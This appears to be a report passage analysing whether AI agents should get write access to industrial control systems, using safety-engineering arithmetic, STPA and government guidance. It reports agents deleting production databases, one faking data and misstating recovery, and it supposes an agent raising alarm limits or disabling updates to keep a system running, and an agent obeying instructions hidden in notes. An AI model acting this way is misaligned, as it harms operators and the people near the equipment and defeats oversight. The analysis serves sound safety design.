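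Incident databases can preserve early mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor that uses AI-generated summaries, records "permanent data loss," although Lemkin recovered his data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss," which Railway later reversed. Counting these two cases as irreversible harm would overstate how often agents cause it.

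An agent's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation after the event without a reliable record of what caused its action. The Replit agent said it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken. The Replit agent also made a false statement about recovery, which is a reason to check such explanations against logs and permissions.

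None of the incidents described here involved operational technology. If a similar incident happened at a plant, investigators would have to work out whether an outsider had used AI to attack it or the operator's own agent had misused its access. This can be hard to tell at first. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, it described an attacker using an unknown model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own test agents were responsible. The distinction matters for prevention because efforts to keep attackers out would not address an agent that was already inside with valid credentials.

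## Why the same access matters more in safety-critical settings

PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds and had the data back within about three days. An agent that made a similar guess about which boiler it was adjusting could injure a technician just as quickly, and restoring a backup would not undo the injury.

The most obvious reasons to treat access to physical equipment differently are that mistakes can be more severe and harder to reverse. A wrong command can release the energy stored in a boiler, and the people nearby may not know that an agent is involved. Railway allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a plant has no equivalent once the boiler's pressure has risen. A designer can delay the command instead, but only if the process can safely wait.

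People also have less time to step in. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by nine agencies from seven countries in December 2025, urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also warns that when actions are more tightly coupled, one failure is more likely to cause others. Suppose one boiler supplies a hospital's heating, laundry and surgical sterilizers. An agent that shuts it down by mistake stops all three, and the hospital may have to postpone operations.

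Separate sites can also fail together if they use the same model. Suppose ten pumping stations have different controllers, each with an independent 1% chance of misreading an unusual sensor pattern. The chance that all ten misread it is 0.01¹⁰, or effectively zero. If all ten run the same model with the same instructions, a pattern that one station misreads may be misread by the rest, and the chance of ten failures could approach 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but with a shared model, a water company could no longer rely on neighboring stations to cover for a failed one.

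Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. The joint guidance that described the calendar bot, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, suggests having redundant agents validate one another's outputs. Common-cause failures weaken that safeguard, so two copies of one model are a poor check on each other. Models from different companies may be better, but some attacks from the prompt injection competition also worked on models that weren't included in it.

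### An illustrative calculation

The effect of the setting is easier to see when the agent is the same in every setting. Every input below is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Writes per day | 200 |
| Wrong writes | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cost of undoing an error in an office | $50 |
| Wrong writes in a plant that call on a protective system | All of them |
| Chance that the protective system fails when called on | 1 in 100 |
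| Cost of an accident if it fails | $5 million |

The agent makes 200 × 365 = 73,000 writes a year, of which 73 are wrong. In the office, undoing them costs 73 × $50 = $3,650. In the plant, the expected loss is 73 × 0.01 × $5 million = $3.65 million.

The plant's loss is 1,000 times the office's at any error rate, and halving the error rate would halve both losses. The plant's loss would fall to $3,650 only if the agent made just one wrong write per million. Showing with 95% confidence that it was that reliable would take about three million writes in a row without an error, or 41 years at 200 a day.

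The assumption that every wrong write requires the protective system to act is pessimistic. In *PLCBench*, many accepted writes had no lasting effect even though the agents were trying to cause harm. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, notes that other layers of protection can reduce how much protection any one safety function must provide.

However, the calculation leaves out the downsides of a successful shutdown. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that an unnecessary shutdown interrupts production, and that stopping and restarting can create new hazards. For example, when a railway signaling system shuts down, staff have to direct trains by hand, and a mistake could put two trains on the same section of track.

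The largest uncertainty comes from multiplying 73 errors by a 1-in-100 chance of failure. This is valid only if the protective system's failures are independent of each other, and in real equipment they often aren't.

### How often a protective system can be called on

In IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, a demand is an event that requires a protective function to act. A function operates in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation. An agent that causes 73 demands a year would move a function designed for low demand well into high-demand mode.

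The standard measures reliability differently in the two modes. For low demand it uses the average probability that the function fails when needed. For high demand it uses how often the function itself breaks down in a dangerous way. Lundteigen and Rausand give the corresponding accident rates:

- **Low demand:** accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand.
- **High demand:** accidents per year ≤ dangerous failures of the function per year.

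Suppose the boiler's fuel shutoff valve can jam open without anyone noticing, and engineers test it once a year. A jam then goes unnoticed for half a year on average. If the valve fails on 1 in 100 demands on average, it must be jammed 1% of the time, which means it jams about 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. The valve handles all 73 demands a year until it jams, then fails at the next one, on average five days later. If engineers then repair it, the plant has at most 0.02 such accidents a year, and the expected loss is $100,000 instead of $3.65 million.

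A formula in Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* covers both modes:

accidents per year = *λ* × (1 − e^(−*Dτ*/2)),

where *λ* is the rate of dangerous failures, *D* is the number of demands per year and *τ* is the time between tests in years. With one demand every ten years, the jamming valve causes about 0.001 accidents a year, because the annual test usually finds the fault before anything depends on the valve. With one demand a year, the figure is about 0.008. With 73, it is almost exactly 0.02, because a demand nearly always arrives before the test does. Frequent errors therefore take away most of the protection that testing provides. They make accidents about 20 times as likely as they were with one demand a decade, though not 730 times.

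The $3.65 million figure is more accurate if the protective system fails because it has gaps. If its limits miss one in every 100 dangerous conditions the agent can create, each new kind of error has its own chance of getting past them. The safeguards in *PLCBench* had such gaps just below their limits. In practice the owner would probably remove the agent after the first accident, but at 0.73 accidents a year, that accident would happen after 16 months on average.

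Better protective equipment can compensate only up to a point. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes a drum that collects gas from pressurized equipment and releases it to a flare. A safety function has to open the outlet when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical device backs it up. The outlet must not fail to open more than once in 10,000 years.

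If a safety function is called on twice a year, it may fail on at most 1 in 200 demands. At 20 demands a year, the limit is 1 in 2,000, and the number of tests needed rises from about four a year to 36. By the same arithmetic, 73 demands a year would require about 131 tests, or one every three days. Lundteigen and colleagues consider very frequent testing unrealistic, partly because it wears out the equipment. They suggest giving some credit for demands that the system handles successfully, since each one also shows that it works.

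High demand can also require different hardware. Under IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the standard, a function at the second of four safety levels can rely on a single channel in low-demand mode but must tolerate one fault in high-demand mode. A plant that adds an agent may therefore need a second valve or sensor, even if the safety system itself has not changed.

*Control systems*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, says that where failures of an ordinary control system can raise the demand rate on a safety system, designers should account for those failures and keep the two systems independent and separate. An agent that adjusts set points becomes part of the ordinary control system, so designers should include its error rate in the safety calculation.

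### Valid commands that are still unsafe

To count wrong writes, someone must be able to tell which writes are wrong. A command can have the right format, a valid credential and a permitted value, and still be dangerous at the moment it is sent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such commands before they cause an accident. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps: define the losses to prevent, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could happen.

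Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe and illustrates them with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The last column of the table applies them to an agent that helps run a boiler.

| How the action is unsafe | Aircraft brakes | Boiler agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't provide it | No braking after landing | Leaves the target pressure unchanged after a relief valve goes out of service |
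| The controller provides it | Braking during a normal takeoff | Raises the pressure while a technician is working on the steam line |
| Wrong time or order | Braking too late after touchdown | Starts the burner before the fan has cleared leftover gas |
| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed enough | Stops the fan before the gas has cleared |

Whether a command is safe can depend on when it is given. Braking is essential when an aircraft lands but dangerous during takeoff. Leveson and Thomas observe that engineers would never include a control action that was always unsafe, so a list of forbidden commands can't cover most of these hazards. The boiler's software could block the burner from starting until the fan has run for long enough, but it can block a pressure increase during repairs only if it receives a signal that a technician is there.

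Analysts using STPA therefore also identify what information a controller needs to carry out its responsibilities. The aircraft's brake controller needs wheel speeds to detect a skid. The boiler agent needs to know about repairs. More sensor readings would not provide this information, which may appear only on a paper permit or in a conversation between shifts.

Least privilege limits what an agent can do, so it doesn't protect against an agent that fails to act. An outage at the company hosting the model can also stop the agent from acting. This is dangerous when people rely on the agent to act. A plant that relies on an agent to lower the pressure also needs a backup that will lower it if the agent doesn't.

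The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for agent systems generally, because security risks often come from interactions between components rather than a single flaw. STPA identifies ways that harm could happen but doesn't estimate their likelihood, so it can't replace the failure rates in the functional safety standard IEC 61508, though it can show which failures those rates leave out.

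### What government agencies advise

The nine agencies place language models mainly at the business levels of a plant's networks and advise that these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT. They reason that the models may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

For other uses, CISA and its partners prefer designs that push data out of the OT network, so that the AI system has no standing connection into it. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to keep a way to return to traditional automation or manual operation. Where AI changes control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds and points for human intervention, so their guidance is not a complete ban on AI control.

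The May 2026 guidance on agents, from six agencies including ASD's ACSC, covers IT environments and refers readers to the OT document for plants. It still advises organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It says people should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Until standards mature, the agencies recommend putting reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

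Both documents are expert opinion. Neither reports an experiment comparing plants with and without AI control, or accident rates for either kind of plant. The OT guidance is voluntary and acknowledges contributions from BP and several companies that sell security products. The agencies may know of incidents that haven't become public, and their reasoning is consistent with the engineering argument, but "almost certainly" expresses their confidence rather than a measured probability.

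Later guidance has dealt more with attackers and incident response. On October 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency issued advice on "zero trust" for operational technology, which means continually checking every user, device and communication because an intruder may already be inside. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the agency acknowledged that older equipment may not support the controls used in office systems. A plant may then have to enforce an agent's limits in a separate device in front of the PLC. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* adds that the agency believes AI in these systems creates new risks and new openings for attack.

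Twelve days later, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices are also voluntary, and they cover agents in general, not only those in plants.

### The case for write access

Keeping an agent away from the controls has drawbacks that the official guidance doesn't quantify. Google's data-center cooling system, for example, could adjust settings more often once operators no longer had to apply its recommendations by hand. Wasted energy costs money and causes pollution, and a plant that runs further from its best settings may also be less safe.

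Process plants have long let automatic controllers act within limits and backed them with separate safety systems, because engineers don't assume that the controllers are perfect. An advocate of write access could therefore ask why a language model kept within the same limits should face a stricter rule than other imperfect controllers.

Part of the answer is that language models are harder to characterize. Unlike the cooling system, a language-model agent that reads maintenance notes could follow instructions hidden in them. Its errors may also vary more than a simple controller's, which makes it harder to show that the safety system covers them. These differences weaken the comparison for an agent that reads free text and has a shell, but they matter much less if the agent can only propose a number to software that enforces the limits.

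Speed is another argument for letting agents act. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, who says an alert about a cyberattack can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. If intruders can steal data within minutes of breaking in, waiting for a person to decide may be too slow.

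Roth's own remedy, however, is to reduce what attackers can reach. A fast automatic shutdown also needs limits. An attacker who could fool the defending agent might use it to stop the plant, and stopping isn't always safe. A hospital needs heat in winter, and some chemical reactions need continuous cooling. Letting an agent disconnect an office link to the plant is easier to justify than letting it switch off a pump.

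The objection to human approval is stronger. Reviewing 200 proposed changes a day at one minute each would take an operator three hours and 20 minutes. At the assumed error rate, a wrong proposal would appear about once every five days, among roughly 1,000 correct ones. To keep the agent from causing more than one demand a year, the operator would have to catch 72 of the 73 errors, which would be hard for someone who has learned to expect correct proposals.

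Human approval works better when requests are rare. If an agent needs permission for only two unusual changes a week, an operator can spend 20 minutes reviewing each. A rule outside the model has to separate routine changes from unusual ones, because an agent that misjudges a change may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

Some plants may struggle to take back control. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure comes secondhand from an industry coalition's report, but it suggests that manual operation may not be a reliable fallback in long outages. CISA and its partners add that heavy reliance on AI can erode operators'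 manual skills, which would make the problem worse. An agent that fails should therefore hand control to the plant's ordinary automation first, as Google's cooling system did.

### Four designs for one boiler

The dispute is easier to settle for a particular process than for plants in general. Suppose the hospital's boiler normally runs at 7 bar, and a separate safety system cuts off its fuel at 10 bar. An agent could help run it with any of four levels of access.

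| Design | What the agent can do | What a wrong output does | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Analyze sensor data sent out of the plant | Misses a fault or raises a false alarm | Operators who keep watching for themselves |
| Recommending | Propose a new target pressure | Nothing unless an operator enters it | Careful review |
| Bounded write | Set a target between 6 and 8 bar, in small steps | Wastes fuel or leaves the hospital short of steam | Limits the agent can't change |
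| Unrestricted write | Change any setting, alarm or control program | Anything the equipment allows | Mainly the model |

The read-only design suits work such as predicting when a pump will need repair. If the plant sends its data out through a one-way link, even a hijacked agent can't send a command back. The agent could still leak details of the plant that would help an attacker, and operators who rely on it may overlook a danger it misses.

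An agent that only recommends actions is somewhat less efficient, but it lets operators use what they know about repairs and other events that no sensor records. This works well for a few important decisions a day. With 200 small ones, the operator is likely to start approving them without really checking, and the design then has the risks of write access without the limits that would be placed on an agent that had it.

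With bounded write access, a device on the plant's side checks each request. It refuses targets outside the allowed range and limits how far and how often the target can move, because repeated swings between 6 and 8 bar could damage the boiler even though both values are allowed. If the agent sends nothing for ten minutes, the device returns the target to 7 bar, which covers some of the omissions that STPA identifies. The right limits depend on the plant's condition. For example, when a relief valve is out of service, 8 bar may no longer be safe, and someone has to lower the maximum.

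Suppose these limits prevent 99 of every 100 wrong writes from placing a demand on the safety system. The agent then causes 0.73 demands a year instead of 73, which returns the safety system to low-demand mode. The expected loss falls to about 0.73 × 0.01 × $5 million = $36,500 a year. If the agent saved $50,000 a year in fuel, the savings would exceed the hospital's expected loss by this estimate.

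An engineer might still reject the design because it would allow an accident about once in 137 years. The limit for the flare drum in Lundteigen and colleagues' case was once in 10,000 years. Where people could be hurt, a plant normally has to meet such a limit whatever the savings, so the hospital would need a narrower range or another layer of protection. Bounded write access is much easier to justify at a data center, where a wrong setting is more likely to waste energy or overheat a server.

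Unrestricted access undermines the calculation because the 1-in-100 failure rate assumes that the agent can't affect the safety system. An agent that can rewrite control programs may be able to reach that system too. ASD's ACSC warns that an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent told to keep the boiler running might raise an alarm limit that kept interrupting it. That mistake would both create the danger and remove the protection against it. The data-center system that benefited from direct control had strict limits, so its results don't support giving an agent unrestricted access.

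A plant can give an agent different levels of access to different functions. The hospital could let the agent lower the target pressure within the range on its own, require an operator's approval to raise it, and limit the agent to a read-only copy of the safety system's data.
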